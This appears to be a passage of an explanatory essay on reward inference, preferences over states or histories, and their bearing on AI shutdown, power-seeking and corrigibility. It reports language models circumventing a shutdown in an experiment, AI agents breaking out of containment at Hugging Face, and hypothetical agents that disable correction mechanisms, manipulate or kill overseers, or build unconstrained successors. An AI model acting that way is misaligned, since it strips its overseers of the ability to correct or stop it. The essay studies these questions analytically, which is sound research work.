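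Most of these ambiguities are harmless if we want to compute an optimal policy for the environment we've been watching, but they matter when the environment changes. If a taxi replaces the bus, rewards of 3 and 1 imply that the pensioner will ask for the beach, and rewards of 2 and 2 imply that she won't mind where she goes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, and the new environment changes the action's probability of leading to each state, then the evidence from the old environment is consistent with any expected reward at all for that action in the new one.

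People still get useful results from these methods. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The roads stay much the same from one trip to the next, so ambiguities about unfamiliar environments do little damage. (What the system learned was how people weigh traffic, hills and scenery, which are features of the route and not of the destination.)

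### Separating values from mistakes

So far, we have assumed that we know how the agent turns its values into choices. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics that explains noise differently. On the economists' account, the pensioner always does what is best for her, but an observer can't see all her reasons. She goes to the museum 27% of the time because on those days it is raining, say, or a friend is in town. Kang proves that the two accounts, with suitable conventions, predict exactly the same data. So we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a trip to the museum was a random departure from her usual preference or the right choice that day.

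Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this problem as general as possible in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. We observe only the policy, p(R), and want to recover R.

Without assumptions about the planner, we can't. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So all of these fit a pensioner who always goes to the beach:

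- She likes the beach and is good at getting what she wants.
- She hates the beach and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She likes nothing in particular and goes out of habit.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not rule out explanations that assign no value to states. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But we can turn the policy into an explanation with hardly any extra code, by pairing a planner that always follows the policy, whatever the reward, with a reward of zero. That explanation is therefore among the simplest. So is one that pairs a planner that looks only one step ahead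 with a reward function that, much like Shah's construction, gives a point for each action the agent in fact takes.

Simplicity also does not distinguish an agent's values from their opposite. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, then so do −R and a planner that negates the reward before applying p. The second pair is almost as simple as the first, because its code needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

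Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much stronger, and why. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a machine whose errors have a simple pattern. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

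Coherence arguments can perhaps supply the missing assumption, but only if the agent is nearly perfect. If capable agents avoid dominated strategies, then none of them reliably does the opposite of what it wants, and we can reasonably rule out the pensioner who hates the beach. But when an agent still makes mistakes, we have to decide which of its choices are the mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say it is well known that the standard assumptions about how people choose are wrong in most applications. Even a perfect agent's behaviour leaves all the ambiguities from shaping unresolved.

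People can judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. Their result also concerns an observer who sees only the policy. Someone who could examine how an agent makes its decisions, or who knew how it came to make them that way, would have other evidence.

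### Narrowing the range

Observing an agent in more environments helps with some of these problems. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent is noisily rational in the way their model assumes, we can recover its reward function up to a constant by watching it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. The environments have to differ in a way that makes the candidate reward functions lead to different behaviour. Letting the pensioner stay at home did this for her two reward functions, but adding a second museum wouldn't have. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grids that have the same features in different layouts. A reward function learned in the first grid works in both, but learning in the second leaves an ambiguity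 that can cause failures in the first.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier results to very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. It finds that behaviour in a single environment determines rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to events that never happen.

Observing an agent in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. An agent that wants −R, but whose planner reverses the reward, behaves the same in every environment as an agent that wants R and plans rationally.

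When we already know the planner, we can narrow the range by preferring simple reward functions, such as those with the fewest non-zero entries. If we apply this to the pensioner and allow any shaping that keeps her rewards dependent on places alone, two candidates are left. Either she likes the beach, which is worth 2 while everywhere else is worth 0, or she dislikes the museum, which is worth −2 while everywhere else is worth 0. Neither matches the rewards we began with, which were 3 for the beach and 1 for the museum, so a preference for simplicity can rule out the true reward function.

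*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a different rule, which picks out a single reward function by least squares. This rule makes clear what the method is estimating, but it gives no reason to think that the agent values states in that way.

Economists often have to accept such assumptions to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and had varied little. The researchers estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, and used these estimates to predict that lower taxes on cars and higher taxes on petrol would benefit most people and reduce pollution. The prediction's accuracy depends on the assumptions about how drivers choose.

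### Whose description of the states?

All these methods start from a list of states that the observer has written down. The agent may divide up the world differently, and may change how it does so.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function is defined on the states of its own model of the world. Suppose it wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being a model of what there is.

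In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Most people would say that it should still go to the right-hand end. But in the old model, "the right-hand end" and "the fourth square from the left" were the same state, so we could not have told from an agent's behaviour which of the two it wanted.

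To translate between the two models, de Blanc proposes using a program that searches for a mapping in each direction. The mappings should let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible, both in where the agent's moves lead and in what it will see. In the best mapping his program found, each end of the new model corresponds to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square corresponds to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. Because the right-hand ends correspond, the agent that wanted to reach that end in the old model still wants to reach it in the new one.

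The same mapping has odder results for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. No choice the agent made in the old corridor could confirm or refute those values. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own sensor readings, whose meaning doesn't depend on the model. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and because the agent might learn to manipulate the readings.

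In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth treated the states as given. He had asked what they are in an earlier essay, *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Most of the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are *latent variables*, parts of a person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. People want others to be happy, not merely to look happy, and they can want this for someone they will never meet. So their values seem to be about the actual world. But they define those values using variables in their own models, which may include things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

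Even if such a person is a perfect expected utility maximiser, behaviour leaves their utility function badly underdetermined. Suppose a stranger's happiness is worth w per unit to you and nothing you do affects it. Each of your options then has an expected utility of

(expected value of what you can affect) + w × (expected happiness of the stranger).

The second term is the same for every option, so it never changes your choice, whether w is 0, 5 or −1,000. We would learn something about w if you had a new option that did affect the stranger. We still couldn't tell what you value when you are mistaken about the world, because your choices depend on your estimates and not on the facts.

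An AI system that is trying to help someone may make bad predictions if it uses that person's model of the world, but its own better model may not contain the things the person values. Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, so even an alien with a very different model would find that studying one tree helps to predict others. But he knows of no satisfactory general method for determining what, if anything, a latent variable corresponds to.

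Suppose the pensioner goes to the beach to keep her late husband's ghost company. In her own model, her utility may depend entirely on states, since she cares where she is and where he is. An observer who lists only home, beach and museum as states will conclude that she values the beach. But she will go to the museum instead if she comes to believe that the ghost has moved there, and we cannot predict from her past trips where she will go if she stops believing in ghosts.

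## What the choice between states and histories means for shutdown and power-seeking

We can predict some of what an AI system will do without knowing which states it values, if the same actions would serve nearly everything it could value. Predictions that AI will seek power rely on this idea. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Whether these intermediate goals help depends partly on whether the final goals are about states or histories.

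### When extra resources are worth taking

Several papers offer theorems meant to make the thesis precise. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, counts *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, among them. The basic condition for a result about resources is easy to derive.

Let F be the set of plans that an agent can carry out with what it has now, and F⁺ the set it can carry out if it first takes some extra resources. Suppose that the agent can leave the extra resources unused and doesn't mind taking them. Then for every plan in F there is an equally good plan in F⁺, so the agent can't lose by taking the resources. It has a positive reason to take them if and only if

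the best utility in F⁺ > the best utility in F.

For example, suppose a robot wants to twitch as many times as possible and has enough power for 100 twitches. A spare battery would power another 100, but fetching it uses as much power as 5 twitches. The robot can twitch 195 times if it fetches the battery and only 100 times if it doesn't, so it should fetch the battery.

The twitching robot in Shah's essay doesn't meet the condition, because it already earns every point available under the utility function made from its policy. If the policy doesn't include fetching a battery, fetching one would lose it a point.

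An agent that cares about how it reaches a state may also object to taking resources. Bob, the honourable debtor, could always use another $2,000, but he doesn't want it if he has to cheat a friend to get it. If an agent's utility depends only on the final state, taking resources can matter to it only through the lasting effects. So the second claim, that utility depends only on world-states, supplies part of the condition. We still need to know whether the extra resources would let the agent reach a state it prefers.

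### Shutdown as one final state among several

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, tried to find out how common such goals are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study Markov decision processes in which the agent gets rewards only for the states it visits. (Shah is a co-author.)

Suppose a machine acts in three steps. It first chooses "on" or "off", then presses a red or a green button at each of the next two steps. If the machine is on, a light shows the colour it has just pressed, and the last colour stays for good. If the machine is off, the light stays dark. The three possible final states are dark, red and green.

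Suppose the machine's utility depends only on the final state, and the three states are worth 5, 2 and 1 in some order. "Off" is the best choice in two of the six possible orders, the ones where dark is worth 5, and "on" is best in the other four. If there were 99 colours instead of two, "on" would be best in 99% of the orders.

When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are comparing the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. One action tends to be optimal rather than another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these permutations favour the first action as favour the second. The definition counts permutations and does not assign them probabilities. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to the dark state and 0 to the others makes "off" the best choice, but two of its three permutations make "on" the best choice.

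For shutdown, their main result concerns agents that care only about long-run average reward. If such an agent could stay in some state forever, and other states like it are within reach, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere else. The agent may still pass through the state, just as a robot may well cross the middle of a room even though it probably won't settle there. But the usual model of shutdown is a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave, so an agent that wants to end up somewhere else has to avoid entering it.

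Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of other lasting situations by going another way. Most reward functions over game states therefore favour not going left, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from then on, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. Once our machine is off, its power is 1/2, the average reward of the dark state. If it is on and has one press left, it can choose the better of red and green, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. Turning itself off therefore reduces the machine's power. The two measures can conflict, however, and Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power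 is suboptimal for most reward functions.

### The same machine with preferences over histories

Turner later compared states with two kinds of history. An *observation history* lists everything the agent sees. An *action-observation history* also lists everything it does. We can use our machine for the same comparison if we assume that it can still press the buttons when it is off, even though nothing happens. If all the outcomes have different utilities, the counts are:

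| What utility is about | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Permutations that favour "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the machine sees | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Everything it does and sees | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

If the machine cares about everything it sees, staying on can lead to four histories (red–red, red–green, green–red and green–green) and turning off can lead to one. If it also cares about which buttons it presses, each choice can lead to four. We can then pair each history that begins with "off" with one that begins with "on" and swap their utilities, so exactly as many permutations of the utilities make "off" the better choice as make "on" the better choice.

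Turner's example is an agent that changes one pixel of a picture at each of 50 steps. If it changes the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. With a picture of four black-or-white pixels, the agent is alive in 16 possible final pictures and dead in one, so at least 16/17 of the permutations favour staying alive. If utility is defined over observation histories instead, there are 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) ways to live and one way to die. If it is defined over action-observation histories, the tendency to stay alive disappears, and Turner concluded that optimal behaviour would tend to look like random twitching.

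If we know only that some utility function over action-observation histories fits an agent, counting gives us no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown. But caring about histories doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. By the same count, an agent that cares about everything it sees tends even more strongly to stay on than one that cares about final states.

The last row of the table also assumes that the machine can still press buttons while it is off. If shutdown ended its actions, there would be one history after "off" and four after "on", and the tendency would be as strong as it is for observation histories. In Turner's model, every action leaves the agent with the same number of possible later actions, whether or not those actions have any effect. This is mathematically convenient, but it is an odd way to describe a machine that has been shut down.

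As in the toy coherence theorem, the amount of detail matters. Turner notes that if the agent's latest action is part of what it sees, an observation history contains everything that an action-observation history does. The same is true if the agent sees the complete state of a world with reversible physics, because each sequence of actions then leads to a different state. The theorem also may not apply when outcomes depend on chance. If one choice leads at random to one of three coloured lights and another leads to one of two, no permutation turns the three-way lottery into the two-way lottery. Turner agreed with a commenter who pointed this out.

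### Whether trained systems are typical draws

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting permutations of a reward function treats them all alike, while designers try to choose good reward functions. A designer who rewards a program for winning at chess chose that function deliberately, and most of its permutations would reward a scattered collection of positions that nobody could describe briefly.

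Shah at first thought that the results would survive if we gave simpler functions more weight, but he withdrew the argument after another commenter found a problem with it. Suppose there is one way to be off and about a million ways to stay on. Given a function that favours "off", we can construct a function that favours any particular way of staying on by swapping it with "off". Specifying which of the million swaps to make takes about 20 bits. If every extra bit halves a function's weight, each new function has about a millionth of the original's weight, so all of them together weigh about as much as the original. The program that makes the swap also needs a description of the environment, which adds more bits and lowers their combined weight further. Simple goals might still tend to favour staying on, since a machine whose goal is to collect coins can usually collect more that way, but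 counting permutations doesn't establish this.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied similar reasoning to training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in the states it visited during training. The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or move to other new states. If it has learned a function that favours shutting down, swapping the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for a new state it can keep returning to produces a function under which a sufficiently patient agent won't shut down. Neither state occurred in training, so both functions fit the training equally well. The more new states there are that the agent can keep returning to, the less likely it is to shut down.

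Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training also affects what a system does in situations it hasn't encountered before. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't have to work out from scratch whether to steal an unattended albino snake. Similarly, a system that has learned to honour requests may well honour a new request to shut down. This is a strong objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely. But it doesn't show how well a particular system has learned to honour shutdown requests, and Thorstad accepts that training may need to include more of them.

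In a 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered many decision procedures, including random and learned ones, and found that a tendency to seek power requires only that the procedure be *retargetable*. Roughly, this means that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. Dropping the optimality assumption makes the result more realistic, but we still need to know which settings training will produce.

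Turner became much more critical of his earlier work. In a note he added in 2023 to a related post, he stood by the narrow technical claims but called them "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that reward in training is usually a signal for adjusting a system, so we shouldn't assume the system adopts the reward function as its goal.

### Correcting an agent that values final states

A *corrigible* AI system lets people shut it down or change it, and doesn't provoke them into doing so. Turner's *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021), the post he added that note to, gives a small example in which an agent that values only final states can't be corrigible in any useful way.

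The agent has ten steps and gets a reward R only for where it is at the end, which can be A, B or C. At the first step it can disable the mechanism that people use to correct it, and then go wherever it likes. Otherwise, people correct it, and it has to end up where they choose. Suppose they choose C. Allowing the correction is optimal if and only if

R(C, corrected) ≥ the highest of R(A, uncorrected), R(B, uncorrected) and R(C, uncorrected).

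If the reward depends only on the letter, R(C, corrected) equals R(C, uncorrected). Allowing the correction is then optimal only if the agent values no other place more than C. It is never strictly better than disabling the mechanism, because the agent could disable it and go to C anyway. The agent will accept correction to any of A, B and C only if it values all three equally. As in the toy coherence theorem, this is the trivial case in which every policy is optimal.

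Suppose instead that the reward also depends on whether anybody has corrected the agent, with every corrected state worth 10 and every uncorrected state at most 5. The agent will never disable the mechanism. But if people wouldn't normally correct the agent, and it can trick them into doing so, it will, to get the 10. A corrigible system doesn't provoke correction either, so this reward function also fails.

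One commenter suggested paying the agent exact compensation at the moment of correction, so that it would be indifferent to being corrected. Turner replied that manipulating people would still be one of its optimal choices. Another commenter observed that the proof works only because the outcomes are final states. A utility function over histories can subtract points whenever the agent disables the correction mechanism. Turner had considered something similar and regarded it as a "hacky prohibition" rather than a deep solution. The commenter replied that the example shows why we may need such prohibitions, since corrigibility is about the methods an agent uses, not the state it ends up in.

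The conflict between coherence and corrigibility in Turner's example comes from combining coherence with the second claim, so the example is not evidence that coherence and corrigibility conflict in general. An agent that dislikes tampering with its off-switch can have preferences over histories that satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom.

### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Byrnes argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that the idea of people being able to turn off an AI when they want to isn't about future states. He contrasts "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". Suppose an AI system takes power in 2040 and gives it back in 2090, leaving the world of 2100 just as it would have been if people had been in charge the whole time. The humans ultimately wind up in control in this history, but they don't remain in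 control throughout. A ranking of the possible states in 2100 can't place the history in which people never lost control above this one, because both end in the same state.

Making the system want whatever future states its overseer wants isn't enough to ensure it accepts shutdown. Byrnes describes how such a system might resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take the overseer's brain apart to learn exactly what they wanted, and then bring that about.

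Byrnes's own proposal is a machine that wants to make paperclips but also wants people to remain in control. It would give each plan two scores for how well the plan matches two ideas, that there will eventually be lots of paperclips and that people will remain in control. It would combine the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and pick the plan with the highest result. Byrnes expects that the machine wouldn't choose to remove its concern for human control or build a successor without it, because such a plan would get a poor second score. He admits that the machine could still do either by accident.

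Byrnes's proposal isn't concrete enough to assess as a safety measure. Suppose a takeover scores 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for keeping humans in control, while a more modest plan scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the two scores have equal weight, the modest plan wins by 0.75 to 0.5. If paperclips have a weight of 0.8, the takeover wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Byrnes doesn't specify the weights. He also leaves open how to teach a machine such concepts and what happens in strange situations where they break down, which he calls an important and difficult question. Nor is he sure that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right concept.

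A commenter on the post argued that histories aren't enough either, because control is counterfactual. It depends on what would happen if people tried to turn the machine off, even if they never do. Suppose two machines spend a year making paperclips and nobody touches the switch. One would have stopped if asked, and the other would have resisted. The events of the year can be the same in both cases, but people controlled only the first machine.

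Byrnes suggested ranking three histories from best to worst: he doesn't press the switch, he presses it and the machine stops, and he presses it and the machine continues. The commenter replied that a machine with these preferences would try to influence whether he pressed the switch. If he does press it, the ranking favors histories in which the machine also stops, but control requires the pressing to cause the stopping.

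Byrnes then proposed scoring each complete history by whether the machine is being corrigible in it, counting what goes on inside the machine. A history in which the machine is only waiting for a chance to resist would get a low score, even if the chance never came. The commenter accepted that this might work without going beyond preferences over histories, but saw a problem of self-reference. Suppose the best history is one in which the machine simply follows a certain rule. A machine that considers many histories, finds this one and then adopts the rule isn't the machine in that history, because it reasons differently.

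Another commenter said that corrigibility is about policies, since it concerns what an agent would do in several possible cases, not only what it does in the case that occurs. This seems the clearest way to put it. A history can record a machine's internal state, and an expert might work out from that how the machine would have responded in other cases. But someone still has to say which responses are good, and that requires comparing policies.

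*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a more recent proposal, builds a counterfactual into the goal. It has a system predict how much reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up, and uses these predictions to construct a corrigible version of the original goal. A later version of the paper claims that the method works for nearly any goal without reducing performance. If that holds up, there is little need to restrict what the original goal is about, because the method changes the system's incentives around correction instead.

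### Thornley's theorems

Thornley published three theorems about shutdown in 2024. He wanted to know whether a useful agent could shut down when somebody pressed a button but not try to cause or prevent the press. In his model, which Thorstad sets out in detail, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely.

The first theorem has six assumptions. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer, and its preferences are transitive. It prefers a higher chance of something better to a lower one. It doesn't care if probability moves between two prospects it is indifferent between. It plans by predicting what it will do later and reasoning backwards from there. It is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to influence the button.

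Let U be the lottery the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the lottery it expects if somebody does. The theorem is that an agent that prefers U to P will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers P to U will reliably try to cause it. Suppose U is worth 10 and P is worth 2. A press has a probability of 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it interferes to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The expected utilities are

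leave: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

prevent: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2

cause: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8.

The outcomes in this theorem are histories, so Thornley doesn't assume the second claim. But the sixth assumption has some of the same effect, because it makes the agent indifferent to one part of the route. If we subtract 5 for any attempt to influence the button, preventing a press is worth 4.2 and leaving the button alone is still worth 6, so the agent leaves it alone.

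The other two theorems concern how often an agent will have a preference between U and P, and how much it will give up to act on that preference. If the agent's preferences are complete, it lacks a preference between U and P only when they are exactly equally good, and any small improvement to either one breaks the tie. A more patient agent will give up more. For example, suppose the agent earns 1 a day while it is on and nothing while it is off, starting tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so reducing the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 3.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on is worth 99, and the same reduction is worth 39.6.

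Thorstad accepts the first theorem but doubts it shows that dangerous systems would be hard to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. The request may change its beliefs, since people who urgently want to turn a machine off have probably seen something go wrong. The request is also part of the history. Once asked to stop, an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and tampering with the button, so it violates the sixth assumption.

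In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply removed the behaviour in the three models they tested. We can't infer the models' preferences from this, but their behaviour depended heavily on what people had told them, not only on whether they would finish the problems.

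Thornley thinks it would be hard to train agents to be reliably averse to influencing the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that we need this specific aversion only if agents would otherwise cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that they would. But his alternative also depends on training agents to respect people's wishes even when they have a strong reason to ignore them.

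### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley proposes keeping the sixth assumption and giving up completeness. The agent should have a preference between two histories only if they are the same length. It can prefer making ten paperclips in an hour to making five in an hour, but it has no preference between either and any history that lasts two hours. If pressing the button makes the history shorter, the agent has no preference between being shut down and staying on, so the first theorem gives it no reason to influence the button.

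This proposal relies on outcomes being histories. Two histories of different lengths can end in the same state, apart from what the clock shows, so an agent that cares only about final states will normally have preferences between histories of different lengths. The proposal conflicts with the first claim because it gives the agent preferential gaps, which no utility function can represent. An argument that capable agents must have complete preferences would count against this design, so Petersen and Wentworth's dispute about whether preferential gaps would last matters for shutdown.

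Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in small grid worlds where they could collect coins and press a button to delay shutdown. They measured two things. *Neutrality* is how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

−Σ Pr(length) log₂ Pr(length).

An agent that picks each of two lengths half the time scores 1, and one that always picks the longer scores 0. *Usefulness* is the share of the most coins possible in a game of a given length that the agent collects, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

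Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't capture how much an agent can lose by being neutral. Suppose the best result is one coin in a short game and 100 coins in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long game can collect 100 coins. A fully neutral agent that collects as many as it can in each game averages 50.5, yet its usefulness score is perfect. We can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins to the long game. Thorstad thinks we should have better evidence that shutdown is a serious problem before we accept such a loss.

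The designers wanted some of this loss, because they were trying to avoid an agent that will do anything to get more time. If they want the agent to have more time, they can arrange that themselves instead of leaving the choice to the agent. This is harder when staying in operation is part of the agent's job. A delivery robot that has no preference between running out of power halfway and finishing an hour later may not recharge.

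## Whether training gives AI systems preferences over outcomes

Coherence doesn't imply the second claim, that an agent's utility depends only on world-states, but the way people train AI systems could still make it true of them. Yudkowsky made this kind of argument in a 2026 comment on Shah's 2018 essay. He thought that Shah, in his objection, had lost track of what coherence arguments were about.

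Yudkowsky imagines an agent that will always pay a penny to trade an apple for a banana, a banana for a cherry, and a cherry for an apple. Someone could defend the agent by saying it has an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain those trades. Yudkowsky replies that *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, would remove such a preference. In almost any training environment, the score depends on later results, and a strategy that runs in circles scores lower. He thinks natural selection had the same effect on animals, which mostly behave as though they had ranked desires.

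As evidence, he pointed to a July 2026 intrusion by AI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to hack their way out of the environment meant to contain them. The incident fits Yudkowsky's picture of agents that make progress instead of repeatedly returning to where they started. But it is weak evidence for the second claim, because an agent that valued the result of the break-in and one that valued the act of breaking in could both have done it.

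Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason not yet given. (Both commenters used "outcomes" to mean future results, which is narrower than the sense used so far.) The second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will do alarming things such as gathering power. On this reading, Shah's point was only that the argument needs the first part. For example, an agent whose only desire is to act at random without looking ahead will plan less as it gets better at satisfying that desire.

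The commenter agreed that training can supply the first part. AI companies already use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by running code the model wrote. The commenter even strongly expects, by default, that powerful AI will care almost exclusively about results. Other possible reasons for this, besides training methods, include competition between developers or one careless developer, but each has counterarguments and none is a theorem.

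A third participant then said that "coherence arguments" had always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's about training, while the commenter thought the phrase had always meant the second part. The division matters whichever way the phrase is used, because a prediction about how companies will train their systems can be wrong even if every theorem is right.

The commenter illustrated this with a play stock market in a school. The pupils don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but they love making share prices match their favourite numbers, such as 666, and will pass up easy profits for the whole lesson. The third participant answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, and traders who behaved coherently would then dominate the market. That's plausible if there are a few such traders and the game lasts long enough. But this is a claim about who ends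 up setting the prices, and the pupils who went broke would still not want the money.

When Shah wrote his essay, he doubted that people could reach very general AI just by scaling up reinforcement learning. By the time of this exchange, he thought this more likely, and so was more inclined to expect powerful systems with goals, though he still didn't think it was clear that reinforcement learning produces them.

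### What a grade selects for

A small calculation shows which preferences training would remove. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes, taking the first with probability p. The routes earn average scores R₁ and R₂, so the robot's expected score is

J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂.

Let a single adjustable number θ control the choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A common way to train such a system is to move θ in the direction that raises J, by an amount proportional to the slope

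dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂).

Suppose the robot has an hour to deliver a parcel and gets one point for arriving in time. The direct route takes 20 minutes, and a lap of the park adds 30. Both routes earn the point, so R₁ − R₂ = 0 and training doesn't favor either one. Two laps would make the robot late, so if the choice is between the direct route and two laps, the difference in score is 1. At p = 0.5 the slope is then 0.25, and training will make the two-lap route increasingly rare.

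So Yudkowsky's argument works well against the preferences he had in mind, which are strong enough to keep an agent going in circles no matter how much it loses, but not against a preference that doesn't lower the agent's score during training. A robot that likes the park and has half an hour to spare can keep its preference, just as the toy coherence theorem allows detours that don't lower the value of the final state. A designer could remove this preference too, by subtracting 0.01 points for every minute. The direct route is then worth 0.8 points and the lap 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.075 at p = 0.5.

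The designer could also subtract a point whenever the robot cuts through somebody's garden. The robot may leave no trace there, so this grade depends on the history rather than the final state. Grading therefore pushes a system to behave as if whatever is graded matters, whether that is results or methods. Whether training supports the second claim depends on what developers grade and what their graders can detect.

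It is also a further step from behaviour that scores well to a preference for the result. A commenter on Shah's essay gave a hypothetical example about a chess program that searches through possible moves. If the search uses up the computer's memory, the operating system may shut down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and judge positions better, so training could strengthen the habit of starting with a very wide search. From outside, this would look like a machine that kills its competitors to get resources. But the program has no representation of other programs or of memory, only of chess positions. (Another commenter noted that a programmer could prevent all this by capping the program's memory, without needing a theory of goals.)

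### Competition among an agent's own motives

If training produces a system that cares about both the future and how it gets there, someone might argue that this mixture wouldn't last. In 2025, Byrnes discussed one version of this argument, which he called the Internal Competition Argument. According to it, as an AI system reflects on what it wants, its preferences about future results will displace its other preferences. The system would end up as what Byrnes calls a pure consequentialist, an agent that cares only about the state of the world in the distant future.

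Byrnes doesn't find this convincing. He thinks an AI could apply all its intelligence to satisfying the other preferences, just as it does with its preferences about the future. In his view, people tend to imagine them instead as rules that the AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes.

One commenter replied that an AI system can be enthusiastic about following a rule and still find loopholes in it. A delivery robot that wants to be quick and never to enter a garden will look for plans that achieve both, and it may throw the parcel over the hedge. The robot wouldn't treat this as a loophole, because the plan satisfies both preferences.

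The same commenter had a better argument, about AI systems that build successors. An AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build a successor that wants this too, but an AI that only objects to committing murder itself has no reason to pass on that objection. Suppose a system gains 10 if a sale goes through and loses 100 if it tells a lie, and the sale requires a lie. The system won't lie, but it can gain the 10 without losing the 100 by building an assistant that has no objection to lying.

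The commenter compared such a preference to disgust at picking up insects. You may not want to lose your disgust, but you are happy for someone else to pick up the insects. If the disgust got in the way of something important, you might choose to get rid of it. The commenter suspected that our objection to murder feels sturdier because we also want people not to suffer and die.

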